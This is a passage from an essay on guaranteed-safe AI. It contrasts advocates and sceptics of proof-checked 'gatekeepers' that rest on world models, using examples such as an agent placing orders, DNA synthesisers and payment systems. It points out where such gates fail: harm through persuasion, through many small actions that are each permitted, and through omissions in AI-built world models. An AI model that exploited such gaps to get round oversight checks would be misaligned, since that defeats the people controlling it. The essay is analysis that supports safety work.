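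Analysts who ask these questions about the command "place an order" can find the missing inhalers, the fraudulent request, a replacement order sent before the old one is cancelled, and a standing order that continues after the pupil who needed it has left. They don't need a world model to find any of these, and several could become new properties for the gate. The method depends on what the analysts can think of. They can list nearly everything a card payment does, but it's much harder to list what a persuasive email could lead a stranger to do, so hazard analysis is weakest in the same places as the world model.

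### Where the sides really differ

Both sides accept that a proof about the world is a proof about a model of it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. A sceptic can agree and still ask what happens when nobody can check a stated assumption. If a guarantee depends on an estimated ε, a sceptic would call the guarantee itself an estimate, and that disagreement is partly about what the word "guarantee" means.

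They differ more over which harms matter most. Verified gates on DNA synthesisers, payment systems and power station controls could prevent a great deal if a catastrophe would have to involve such machines, even without a model of how people behave. The gates would do little against harm caused by persuasion or by many small actions that are each permitted.

Advocates also argue that designers can choose how much freedom an agent has, so nobody should deploy an agent in a dangerous role if it can't be modelled. Sceptics expect companies to deploy it anyway, because it will be more useful than a restricted one. No theorem can settle this disagreement, but ARIA's own doubts about agreement on gatekeepers count in favour of the sceptics' view.

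The last difference is over how much to rely on AI to build the model. A small checker can catch a false proof, no matter how clever the AI that wrote it, but no such checker exists to catch an omission from a world model, such as a supplier's unpaid invoices. Ammann wants to use AI agents without trusting them blindly, but concedes that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.
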